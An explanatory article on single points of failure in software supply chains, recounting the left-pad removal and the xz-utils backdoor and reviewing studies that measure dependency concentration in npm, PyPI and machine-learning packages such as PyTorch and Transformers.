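# Single points of failure in machine learning libraries and model hubs

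## Software dependencies, left-pad, xz-utils and the parts of an AI deployment

A single point of failure in software is a component whose fault alone makes many systems fail, because the fault spreads to them and they have no ready substitute. Machine learning has several plausible candidates. Most teams that deploy a language model write little of the code themselves and rely on open-source libraries that other people maintain. They often also download another organisation's model from a model hub, a site that stores and serves models (Hugging Face is the largest). If thousands of deployments share one library or hub, a fault there can reach all of them.

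General-purpose software had single points of failure long before chatbots. The two standard examples are the 2016 removal of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript package, and the backdoor that an attacker placed in the compression software xz-utils, discovered in 2024. Whether machine learning is exposed in the same way matters for safety as well as uptime, because a model is always tested on particular software, and a change to that software can make the test results out of date.

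### What happens during an installation

Programmers share code as packages, bundles of files with a name and a version number. Tools install packages automatically from a public service called a package registry. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers, who include most people in machine learning, mostly use PyPI.

*On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (Kula, Ouni and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of eslint, a package that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. Eslint needs another package, user-home, to find the user's home folder, so user-home is a dependency of eslint. User-home is only two lines of code, which call a third package, os-homedir, to find the folder. This makes os-homedir a transitive dependency of eslint, meaning one that eslint depends on through one or more other packages. A developer who installs eslint has probably never heard of os-homedir, yet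 eslint can break if os-homedir does.

Each dependency has a version requirement, which can be a range. On npm, `^1.0.0` accepts 1.0.0 and any later release below 2.0.0, so if the maintainer publishes 1.0.1, a fresh installation can pick it up without anyone choosing to upgrade. Pinning instead fixes a dependency to one exact version or file hash. *Repeatable Installs*, a guide for Python's standard installer, pip, describes pinning with a line such as `SomePackage == 1.2.3`. The command `pip freeze` writes such a line for every installed package, including transitive dependencies. A developer who skips that step may pin the package they chose and still receive new versions of its dependencies.

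Pinning a dependency to a version number also doesn't guarantee which file is installed. One release on PyPI can hold several files, and until 2026 anyone with a project's upload credentials could add a new file to a release that was years old. An installation pinned to that version might then have fetched the new file. PyPI's administrators closed this gap and knew of no attacker who had used it (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Pinning a hash is stricter, because a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a different file gives a different hash. In pip's hash-checking mode, the installation stops with an error if any dependency lacks a pinned version or a hash.

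Pinning a dependency to an exact version also blocks fixes released under a newer version number. After left-pad was removed from npm in 2016, another developer quickly published a functionally identical replacement as version 1.0.0, but many builds kept failing because some packages explicitly required version 0.0.3.

### The left-pad removal

left-pad was 11 lines of JavaScript that added characters to the left of a piece of text until it reached a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had also published a package under the name kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. The two sides could not agree. Kik turned to npm, Inc., the company behind the registry, and npm decided in Kik's favour. On 22 March 2016 Koçulu withdrew everything he had published there, 273 packages by npm's count and more than 350 by his own.

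Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began recording hundreds of failures per minute. Babel, which translates newer JavaScript into older JavaScript, and the text editor Atom both depended on a package named line-numbers, which depended on left-pad. Programs that were already running kept working because they had their own copy of left-pad, but developers could no longer install or build them from scratch.

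Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, had published a functionally identical left-pad as version 1.0.0. The errors continued because line-numbers required exactly version 0.0.3, and npm's rules did not let Westland reuse that number. A range such as "0.0.3 or later" would have accepted his copy. npm's staff restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup, a step they called unprecedented, and finished at 4:55, about two and a half hours after the disruption began.

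The single point of failure in the left-pad incident was the registry entry more than the code. Any programmer could rewrite left-pad in a few minutes, and one did. But thousands of projects referred to it, directly or through other packages, and some of those references specified a package name and version number that only the registry's operators could restore.

npm and Koçulu still give different accounts of what happened. npm complained that Koçulu gave no warning to the developers whose projects depended on his. Koçulu (2024), in *left-pad*, replies that he had asked npm to remove his packages and waited for an answer, and that npm then gave him the script that removed them all at once. The two accounts can both be true. He adds that npm showed no usage figures at the time, so he could not tell what would break. This situation seems to me too common to blame on one man's temper.

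Packages like left-pad were common on npm. Kula and colleagues examined 169,964 npm packages that July and classed 47% of them as micro-packages, with at most one function in the main file.

The following week npm changed its rules. An author could still withdraw a version less than 24 hours old. After that, the author had to ask support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other people's installations. npm also began to put placeholders where whole packages had been removed. Anyone could have taken Koçulu's abandoned names. Volunteers did so within minutes, some with dummy packages meant to keep malicious ones out, but an attacker could have taken the names first. npm now lets an author withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After 72 hours, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

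PyPI has been more permissive. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to change PyPI's rules, compared 13 registries and found that nine barred or restricted deletion by users, while PyPI left it unrestricted. It also lists Python incidents similar to left-pad. In July 2022, for example, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project without realising that this would remove every past release, causing breakage in projects such as the testing tool pytest. Maintainers can instead "yank" a release. According to PyPI's documentation, installers skip a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches an exact pin. The proposal would have barred users from deleting releases after 72 hours, leaving yanking as the only option. Woodruff and Challande withdrew it in September 2025 because the discussion had shown that Python's formal proposal process was not necessarily the place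 to set PyPI's deletion policy.

### The xz-utils backdoor

XZ Utils compresses files and includes liblzma, a library that other programs load when they need compression. Lasse Collin helped design the XZ file format between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the software for years, unpaid.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they look fine even in retrospect. In the spring of 2022, other unfamiliar names appeared on the mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" complained that patches sat there for years, and in early June wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he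 could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". About two weeks later, "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy about his health and suggested that he hand over at least part of the work. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints never appeared anywhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks someone probably invented them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By the end of December, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first release, 5.4.2. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 recorded code changes and 307 mailing-list messages, among other records, and found that Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance in 2023. This was real work that the project needed, including translations and the build system.

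In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in files disguised as test data, then published version 5.6.0 of xz-utils on 24 February. The release archive contained a component, absent from the public source repository, that inserted the hidden code when a Linux distribution built the package. Version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor, followed on 9 March.

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use the compression library liblzma. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify OpenSSH to notify systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, once it is running. The modification loads a systemd library that depended on liblzma, so liblzma became a transitive dependency that OpenSSH's own developers had not chosen. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so their versions of OpenSSH did not load liblzma this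 way. On an affected server, an attacker with the right secret key could run commands without logging in. Przymus and Durieux think the systemd link probably explains the choice of xz, and that the project's lone maintainer and small community added to its appeal.

A change to systemd nearly closed this route by accident. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the change was merged on 5 March. Cox judges that it would have defeated the attack, and reports one researcher's speculation that the prospect of the change made the attacker hurry.

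Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 without it. He had first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to xz itself. By then the altered versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions, and Debian had already rolled back. Collin (Larhzu, 2024) published clean releases on 29 May.

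A less curious developer might have ignored the half-second delay that exposed the backdoor. Systems that had stayed on an older version of xz never received it. Pinning xz to exactly version 5.4 would therefore have kept the backdoor out, although an exact pin had prolonged the left-pad failure.

### The layers of one chatbot

A company might run a customer-service chatbot on its own servers, using an open-weight model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and "open-weight" means the developer has released them for download. A customer types a question into the company's application, which looks up the account and adds some instructions. The application may be the only layer the company wrote.

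The application passes the question to a gateway, software that sits between applications and several model providers and stores the keys for accessing them. LiteLLM is a common choice. The company might use it to send routine questions to its own model and difficult ones to a commercial provider. The stored keys make gateways a target, and in 2026 attackers put credential-stealing malware into LiteLLM's package (PyPI, 2026).

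For the company's own model, the gateway calls an inference engine, which loads the weights and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two well-known engines are vLLM and llama.cpp. vLLM does much of its arithmetic with PyTorch, a framework (a general library for building and running neural networks). llama.cpp has its own arithmetic code and does not need PyTorch, so even a very popular framework is not part of every deployment.

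PyTorch depends on several small Python packages, including Jinja2, which programmers have long used to fill in web-page templates. Chat models take conversations in a fixed layout, with markers around each turn, and inference software commonly uses Jinja2 to produce it. Jinja2 depends on MarkupSafe, a package that makes text safe to insert into web pages. A team that installs PyTorch to run a language model therefore also installs MarkupSafe without asking for it, much as Babel users installed left-pad. Researchers can measure the reach of such a component by counting the packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

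The framework relies on GPU libraries to do arithmetic on graphics processors. On NVIDIA hardware, these include cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices. Westland could republish left-pad in ten minutes because its licence allowed it, but cuBLAS is proprietary, so an outsider would have no right to republish it if it became unavailable.

The remaining parts of an AI deployment, the model's weights and its tokenizer, are data. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and a reviewer cannot read those numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The tokenizer, which is far smaller, turns text into the numbered tokens the model was trained on and turns the model's output back into text. Both usually come from a hub. Hugging Face's standard loading code takes a model's name and, unless the developer specifies a revision, fetches the current contents of the main branch.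 A model name without a revision therefore works like an open version range, so a team that has pinned every Python package may still have left the model unpinned.

### Three kinds of failure

A part of this stack can become unavailable, as left-pad did. Some downloads from PyPI also failed intermittently for about two weeks in August 2026 because of a misconfigured cache node and other faults. These failures are usually easy to notice because installation stops with an error, but finding the cause can take longer. PyPI's engineers narrowed the August problem to a single node with the help of one user's report.

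Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a part. The attacker has good reason to keep the part working, so its users notice little or nothing. Freund reported the xz backdoor 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and finding it even then is considered lucky.

A silent error is a fault that nobody intended and nobody has noticed. Przymus and Durieux cite Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that affected millions of servers. It had been in OpenSSL's releases for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. In an AI system, a silent error need not be a security hole. A chatbot with a slightly wrong tokenizer file or arithmetic routine may still answer fluently, but somewhat worse than the model its developers tested, or just differently from it.

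One incident can involve more than one kind of failure. For weeks, the tampering with xz looked like ordinary error. Testers at Red Hat saw memory errors in the new liblzma in early March, and Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix and a new release. After Freund's warning, GitHub disabled the xz repositories until 9 April, so the response to the tampering made xz unavailable to anyone who fetched it there.

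## How concentration in a dependency network is measured

How far any of these failures spreads depends partly on how many packages need the faulty one. To count those packages, researchers build a dependency graph, in which each package is a point and an arrow runs from it to each of its direct dependencies. Eslint has an arrow to user-home, for example, and user-home has one to os-homedir. Researchers can follow the arrows forwards from eslint to find everything it needs. To find all the packages that need os-homedir, they start there and follow the arrows backwards.

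### Reach and implicit trust

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defines four measures on this graph. One is package reach, the number of other packages that depend on a given package, directly or transitively. Another is a package's implicitly trusted packages, the ones it depends on, directly or transitively.

The other two measures concern maintainers. On npm, a maintainer is anyone with the right to publish new releases of a package. A maintainer's reach is the number of packages that depend on at least one of their packages, and a package that depends on three of them counts once. A package's implicitly trusted maintainers are everyone who can publish at least one of the packages it trusts. Maintainers need separate measures because a developer can split one library into ten small packages. Users then trust ten packages, but an attacker can compromise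 all of them by stealing one account.

In any one graph, the average reach equals the average number of trusted packages, because each pair of a package and something it depends on adds one to both totals. Graphs with very different structures can have the same average. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this with two graphs of six packages each. In one, five packages depend only on p1, so p1 has a reach of 5, the others have 0, and the average is 5/6, or 0.83. In the other, p4 depends on p1, p2 and p3, and the largest reach is only 3. In one arrangement consistent with these numbers, p5 and p6 also depend on p1. Then p1 has a reach of 3, p2 and p3 have 1 each, and the average is again 5/6.

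An attacker who controls p1 can affect five packages in one graph and three in the other. But a user of p4 is less exposed in the graph with the bigger hub, where using p4 means trusting one package instead of three. Anyone searching for single points of failure should look at the packages with the largest reach, while a team worried about its own exposure should count the packages it trusts.

### npm in 2018

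The study used npm's public metadata up to April 2018, which covered 676,539 packages, 4,543,473 direct dependencies and 199,327 maintainers. An average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. When transitive dependencies are included, it relied on about 80 packages from about 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on them, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry.

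The paper's average reach of about 230 looks wrong, because it is inconsistent with an average of 80 trusted packages if both averages cover the same graph. The top-five figures don't depend on either average.

Attackers can use packages well below the top of the ranking. In 2018 someone persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, to give them publishing rights, then used the package to spread code that stole bitcoin. Event-stream had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages had a reach at least as high.

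Influence over npm was also concentrated among maintainers. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and 20 maintainers together reached more than half the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues built this group by starting with the maintainer who had the greatest reach, then repeatedly adding whoever reached the most packages not yet covered. This counts each package once, whereas adding up the individual reaches would overstate the total, because one package can depend on the work of several maintainers. The method is called greedy because it takes the best next step without looking further ahead.

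The greedy method can miss the best group. Suppose maintainer A reaches packages 1, 2, 4 and 5, B reaches 1, 2 and 3, and C reaches 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method takes A, then either B or C, and covers five packages, while B and C together cover all six. No known method finds the best group efficiently in a network the size of npm, so the smallest group that reaches half the registry may have fewer than 20 members, but it can't have more. The level of concern depends on the threat, since 20 maintainers are unlikely to conspire but an attacker could steal their passwords.

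### What reach overstates

For an ordinary bug, reach is an upper limit on the number of programs affected, because a program may install a faulty library and never call the faulty function. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 60 JavaScript packages that found many such cases and concluded that package-level counts probably exaggerate exposure. But when Zimmermann and colleagues did their study, npm ran each package's installation scripts with the user's own permissions, so code in a malicious release could run even if no program ever called the package.

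Reach also gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a package that millions of people download. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) corrects for this by adding up the downloads of every package that a bad release would affect, then dividing by the downloads of all packages. In a September 2023 graph of 1,566,434 npm packages, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential would affect 1.93% of downloads on average. npm served about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so 1.93% would be about 230 million a day. The estimate relies on noisy download counts and assumes that developers accept new releases automatically, as most on npm do.

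### The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

To describe a whole registry with one number, researchers borrow indices from economics. The Gini coefficient usually measures inequality of income or wealth. Applied to packages, it treats reach, or the number of direct dependents, as the wealth. Sort the n packages from the smallest reach, x₁, to the largest, xₙ. Then

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total reach) − (n + 1)/n

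The result is 0 if all packages have equal reach and 1 − 1/n if one package has all of it. Dividing by 1 − 1/n makes the maximum 1, which allows comparisons between registries of different sizes.

In the six-package graph with one hub, the sorted reaches are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the coefficient is 2 × 30/30 − 7/6 = 0.83, or 1 after dividing by 5/6. In the other six-package graph, the reaches are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, which gives 2 × 27/30 − 7/6 = 0.63, or 0.76 after the same division.

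The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which comes from the study of market competition, is the sum of the squared shares, so large shares count for much more than small ones. In the graph with one hub, p1 has a share of 1 and the index is 1. In the other graph, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The reciprocal of 0.44, about 2.3, is the number of packages with equal shares that would produce the same index. Competition authorities often write shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000.

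The two indices can give very different results. Adding 94 unused packages to the second graph raises its Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.98 but leaves its Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 0.44. A registry full of abandoned uploads will therefore have a high Gini coefficient almost regardless of how people use the other packages. Conversely, if two packages split all the use evenly, the Gini coefficient for the pair is 0, meaning perfect equality, even though a fault in either would affect half the users. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.5, which seems a better warning of that risk.

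### Other registries

npm isn't unusual in being concentrated. Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, compared the main registries for Rust, Perl, R, JavaScript, .NET, PHP and Ruby, with more than 830,000 packages between them. They left out packages that no other package required, which avoids the problem of abandoned uploads. On 1 January 2017 the Gini coefficient, scaled to a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.77 for .NET's NuGet to 0.87 for npm. It had been rising in all seven. In each registry, between 6% and 17% of the required packages attracted more than 80% of the dependencies.

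Those figures cover only direct dependencies. To include transitive ones, Decan and colleagues counted the packages that at least 5% of a registry's packages depended on, directly or indirectly. Rust's registry, Cargo, had 99 such packages out of only 7,421. The count was highest and rising fastest in Cargo, npm and NuGet, and almost flat in the PHP and Ruby registries. A registry's rules seem to matter as well as its size. R's registry had unusually shallow chains of dependencies, probably because it archives packages that stop working with current versions of other packages, which gives authors a reason to use fewer dependencies.

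The comparison omitted Java and Python because their dependency data was incomplete. In both, a package's dependencies can vary with the machine that installs it. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) later mapped part of the main Java registry, building outwards from the 5,000 libraries with the most dependents. The resulting graph has 1.4 million points, counting libraries and individual releases separately. A few hubs, including the testing tools JUnit and Hamcrest, had enormous numbers of connections, and 99.81% of the points belonged to a single connected network. Starting from the libraries with the most dependents was bound to produce prominent hubs and a highly connected graph.

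*Popularity and Innovation in Maven Central* (Ede, Dietrich and Zülicke, 2025) provides firmer evidence on Java. It covers nearly the whole registry and also reports high and rising inequality. It found that 20% to 30% of the most popular components have changed each year since 2012, so a list of critical packages goes out of date quickly.

Comparisons between registries depend on what researchers count. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found an average of 74.9 transitive dependencies in Java, 52.8 on npm and 6.1 on PyPI. The npm figure includes tools that only developers need. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 PyPI packages and gives an average of 129.6, about 20 times Arafat's PyPI figure. Much of the gap probably arises because *PyPitfall* counts a package each time it appears in the tree. The packaging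 tool setuptools appears 7.3 million times under that rule, an average of 19 times per package in the study.

### PyPI in 2026

The newest comparable measurement uses a February 2026 snapshot of PyPI, with 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) asked where a change in maintenance would matter most. They scored each package from 0 to 10, based on code changes and issue activity over the previous 90 days. The impact of a change in maintenance is the change in a package's score multiplied by the number of its dependents plus one, which counts the package itself. For a package with 999 dependents and a score of 4, raising the score to 10 has an impact of 6 × 1,000 = 6,000, and letting it fall to 0 has an impact of −4,000.

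730 packages, or 0.10% of PyPI, accounted for about 80% of the total impact in both directions, which shows that Python's dependencies are heavily concentrated. The 80% is a share of a modelled total, not the share of PyPI that would break if those packages had a fault. A package that already scores 10 adds nothing to the improvement side, however many others depend on it.

Tsakpinis and colleagues also classed 311 of the 730, or 42.6%, as having a single maintainer. This figure is rough because they counted one maintainer for any project under a personal GitHub account, even if others helped, and every listed member of an organisation for projects under its account, even if most never contributed code.

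### When maintainers leave

The same person often maintains several packages that depend on one another, so one departure can weaken a whole chain. Schueller and Wachs (2022) simulated this for Rust in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*. In their model, a library's chance of continuing to work is √(c × d), where c is the share of its contributors who remain, weighted by how much each contributed, and d is the share of its direct dependencies that still work. If c is 1/2 and d is 2/3, the library has a 58% chance of continuing to work.

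Their small example has four libraries. One contributor does all the work on library 1 and a quarter of the work on library 2. Libraries 2 and 4 depend only on library 1, and library 3 depends on libraries 2 and 4. If that contributor leaves, library 1 immediately drops to 0 and library 2 drops to √(3/4), or about 0.87. In the next round, libraries 2 and 4 drop to 0 because library 1 has failed. Library 3, which the contributor never worked on, drops to 0 one round later.

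Schueller and Wachs then removed each real Rust contributor in turn, using activity from 2021, and weighted the damage by downloads. Ten people accounted for 43% of the total risk. The model also identified libraries that a count of dependents would miss, including rand and syn, which were among the ten that passed on the most risk but outside the top 100 by transitive dependents.

The model treats a library as certain to fail when its only contributor leaves, but a small, finished library can work for years without changes. The model also doesn't account for a maintainer who stays and does harm. When the attacker Jia Tan joined xz-utils, the project became more active and less dependent on Lasse Collin, which would have looked like an improvement under both this model and PyPI's 2026 maintenance score.

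### When a concentrated component is a single point of failure

A component can be very widely used without being a single point of failure. JUnit is one of the biggest hubs in Java, with over 150,000 recorded uses against about 11,900 for its nearest rival, but nobody can delete it from Maven Central. Java projects also rarely use version ranges, so a bad release would reach them gradually, as each one chose to upgrade. JUnit normally runs during testing rather than in production, so a malicious version could damage developers' machines but would be unlikely to bring down thousands of services at once.

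Four conditions separate a single point of failure from a component that is merely popular. The most obvious is that many systems must depend on the component, directly or through other components. Registry data measures this imperfectly because it omits private applications and software that people get from other sources, such as a Linux distribution.

The fault must also spread automatically, before anyone has time to examine it. Version ranges make this possible, and He and colleagues note that npm writes one by default when a developer adds a dependency. A deletion can spread even faster. If a person has to approve each upgrade, the first few users have a chance to find the problem and warn the rest.

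The component also needs high privilege or a strong influence on results. Privilege is what the code can do to the machine. In 2019 a typical server-side JavaScript package could read files and use the network with all the rights of the application that loaded it, so an attacker could do a lot with even a trivial package. A component can strongly influence results without high privilege. An arithmetic library with no access to files or networks can still corrupt every number a program produces, and a model's answers depend on a great deal of arithmetic.

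Finally, there must be no substitute that users can adopt before serious harm occurs. Code size is a poor guide to how quickly a package can be replaced. *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarises work by Chowdhury and colleagues, who classed about 17% of npm packages as trivial and found that removing one could affect up to 29% of the registry. As with left-pad, the slow part is getting thousands of projects to switch. All four conditions are matters of degree, and no standard index combines them.

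left-pad met them briefly, and only for new builds. More than 5,000 packages depended on it, over 2% of npm at the time, by Decan and colleagues' count, and its removal hit fresh installations at once. Its code had almost no influence on anything, but an installer that can't find one required package stops altogether, so the absence of left-pad did far more than its presence ever had. And for the builds that insisted on the old version number, there was no substitute until npm restored it.

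xz-utils had wide reach through Linux distributions, and its backdoor gave the attacker very high privilege. It failed the test on speed, because the backdoor was still mostly confined to pre-release editions when Freund found it. There was also a good substitute, the previous clean version, but that was no help until his warning told people they needed it. If the backdoor had stayed hidden until the next stable releases, xz-utils would probably have met all four conditions. A graph of npm or PyPI would have given no warning, because the link from OpenSSH to liblzma was the Linux distributions' own addition.

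## How concentrated machine learning frameworks and Python packages are

Registry data should cover machine learning better than it covered the servers that loaded xz-utils, because most machine learning code is in Python and developers install much of it from PyPI, where packages publish their dependencies. But the most detailed map of this part of PyPI uses data from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so it is best treated as a historical record.

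### TensorFlow and PyTorch in 2021

*Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) maps the Python packages that depend on Google's TensorFlow framework and on PyTorch. It uses PyPI metadata downloaded on 4 November 2021, which covered 354,636 packages. Each framework's network includes every package with a release that depended on it, directly or through other packages. TensorFlow's network had 2,567 packages and PyTorch's had 3,278, together less than 2% of PyPI.

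Every package in such a network depends on the framework by definition, so Gao and colleagues removed the frameworks to see which other packages mattered. 65.2% of the packages in the TensorFlow network and 37.6% of those in the PyTorch network then had no dependency links to any other package. Excluding these left 892 packages for TensorFlow and 2,044 for PyTorch.

An algorithm called Leiden then sorted the remaining packages into clusters, groups with many links inside and few to the outside. It found 131 clusters for TensorFlow and 100 for PyTorch, and two of the researchers classified them by shape:

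- An arrow is just two packages, one of which depends on the other.
- A star has at least three packages, and all but one of them depend directly on the remaining one.
- A tree also has a single package at its root, but some members depend on the root only through other members.
- A forest has several roots. One TensorFlow forest had three, all language-processing tools, with 13 other packages depending on them.

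Most TensorFlow clusters were small arrows or stars, but trees, which are built on one root package, and forests, which are built on a few, held 70.7% of the clustered packages for TensorFlow and 92.9% for PyTorch. A fault in a tree's root could reach the whole tree, while a fault in one of a forest's roots might reach only part of the forest.

The two percentages exclude packages that depended only on the framework. When those packages are included, trees and forests held about 25% of the TensorFlow network and 58% of the PyTorch network. PyTorch's dependents therefore relied on one another much more than TensorFlow's did.

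The framework teams made some of the most important packages. The package with the most dependents was official in a quarter of the 20 largest PyTorch clusters and a third of the 15 largest TensorFlow clusters. Torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, had 943 dependents, or 29% of the PyTorch network. An attacker who got into the PyTorch team's accounts might therefore have been able to alter several of these widely used packages at once.

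Packages that declare a dependency but never use it seem to inflate these networks only slightly. Gao and colleagues checked random samples and found that 93.3% of the TensorFlow packages and 98.8% of the PyTorch packages imported what they declared.

### Newer counts

Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, listed 6,944 direct dependents of PyTorch on its *torch* page in April 2026, up from 5,049 on its *Package Usage* page two years earlier. The 2026 count is more than twice the 2021 figure, even though it leaves out packages that depend on PyTorch only indirectly.

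Far more packages depend on NumPy, which provides the arrays of numbers that most scientific Python code works with, than on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Ecosyste.ms counted 28,175 packages that depended on NumPy in May 2024, and its *numpy* page listed 36,144 in April 2026. It counted 2,589 for Transformers in July 2025.

These counts are out of date, and the true ones are probably higher. Ecosyste.ms showed exactly the same number for NumPy in December 2025. Its PyTorch page listed 2.7.1 as the latest release while showing proposals to upgrade projects to 2.11.0.

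The counts also omit important links. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page lists nine required dependencies, including NumPy and several small packages, but not PyTorch, which Transformers normally needs to run a model. A fault in PyTorch could therefore affect Transformers, even though a count of required dependencies would not include that link.

Language models have added new packages that many others depend on. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, searched PyPI and npm by keyword and kept 13,486 packages related to language models. About 99.3% had fewer than five direct dependents within this set. The package with the most was openai (1,891), the client library for OpenAI's commercial service, followed by pandas (1,864), which handles tables of data, and Transformers (1,043).

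Hu and colleagues traced a vulnerability in older versions of Transformers to 1,336 downstream packages. This figure counts the packages the flaw could reach, so it is an upper limit on the number it could harm. Their method also filtered out most general-purpose tools, so they could not determine whether all these packages depend on the same few small ones. Programs that use the openai package also depend on OpenAI's servers, which no package graph includes.

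*ADK Arena* (2026) looked at 51 frameworks for building AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps. A breaking change in pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the expected form, would reach 75% of them. Fourteen of the frameworks used LangChain and ten used LlamaIndex, which are also agent frameworks.

About 74% of the links between these frameworks appeared only in the code, not in the package metadata. So undeclared dependencies in this field may be a bigger problem for researchers than unused ones. But many of the undeclared links are probably optional integrations, which matter only to people who install both frameworks.

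### What applications and model repositories use

To study finished applications rather than packages alone, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, built LLMSCBench, a dataset that covers 3,859 public applications on Hugging Face as well as models and datasets. They read each application's requirements file, which lists the Python packages it needs, and traced the dependencies until they reached packages that had none.

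This produced 8,862 libraries. The number of distinct packages is smaller because the 6,089 libraries that applications named directly include different versions of the same package. Dependency chains were most often seven levels deep (46.61% of chains), and the deepest had 15 levels. Among PyPI packages in general, the most common depth is one, according to *PyPitfall*. Applications probably have deeper chains because they sit at the top of the stack and often install a large framework with all its dependencies.

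Developers whose software has deep dependency chains run a lot of code they did not choose. Depth alone doesn't show concentration, because two applications could each have seven levels of dependencies and no package in common.

Ma and colleagues also checked the libraries against public databases of security flaws and found that 49% of the applications relied on at least one library with a known vulnerability. For about 70% of those applications, a fixed version of at least one affected library was already available. Pillow, an image-processing library, had 36 critical vulnerabilities, more than any other library.

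The 49% is better evidence of how slowly developers update than of how many applications an attacker could break into. New vulnerabilities also keep appearing. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components between January 2025 and January 2026, 162 of them for packages on PyPI.

The code that developers publish with their models shows more directly which packages they have in common. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the repositories of 52 open language models. They searched the code for import statements, so they could find packages that were not listed in any requirements file. They found 482 packages, of which 60.1% appeared only once and 11% appeared more than ten times. PyTorch was in more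 than 75% of the repositories.

The Gini coefficient for package use was 0.63, but it is hard to compare with the figures for whole registries. Liu and colleagues included 94 packages from Python's standard library, such as json and os, which were also in more than 75% of the repositories. These come with Python, so nobody can delete them from PyPI or publish a malicious update there.

Of the 33 repositories that specified package versions, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. This overstates the problem for open version ranges, because Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any affected version. A fresh installation would usually take the newest version in the range, which may be safe. Exact pins are less ambiguous, and 19.8% of them specified a vulnerable version.

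Half of the vulnerabilities in these packages had been in released versions for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them. An earlier study found a median of 39 months for Python packages generally. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible accounted for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities, so the 56.2-month median mostly reflects those three. Even so, it suggests that wide use does not guarantee that silent errors are found early.

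### How far public data represents production

Many of the LLMSCBench applications are demonstrations with few users, and 2,498 had 50 likes or fewer. A bank's customer-service system might use the same libraries, but the bank may have staff who review updates and keep internal copies of packages. The 52 model repositories are mostly research code and date from 2021 on average.

Container images are somewhat closer to production. An image packs a program with nearly all the software it needs, so the program runs the same way on different machines. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : torch* page lists 4,656 public images that include PyTorch. One from Hugging Face has 1,254 dependencies. An image holds its own copies of this software, so a deletion from PyPI or a bad release doesn't affect it until someone rebuilds it.

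Several of the images contain PyTorch versions with a suffix such as "cu117", which identifies a build for a particular version of NVIDIA's software. PyPI doesn't accept version numbers with such suffixes, so these copies must have come from somewhere else, most likely PyTorch's own download site. That site could also be a single point of failure, but PyPI's data doesn't cover it.

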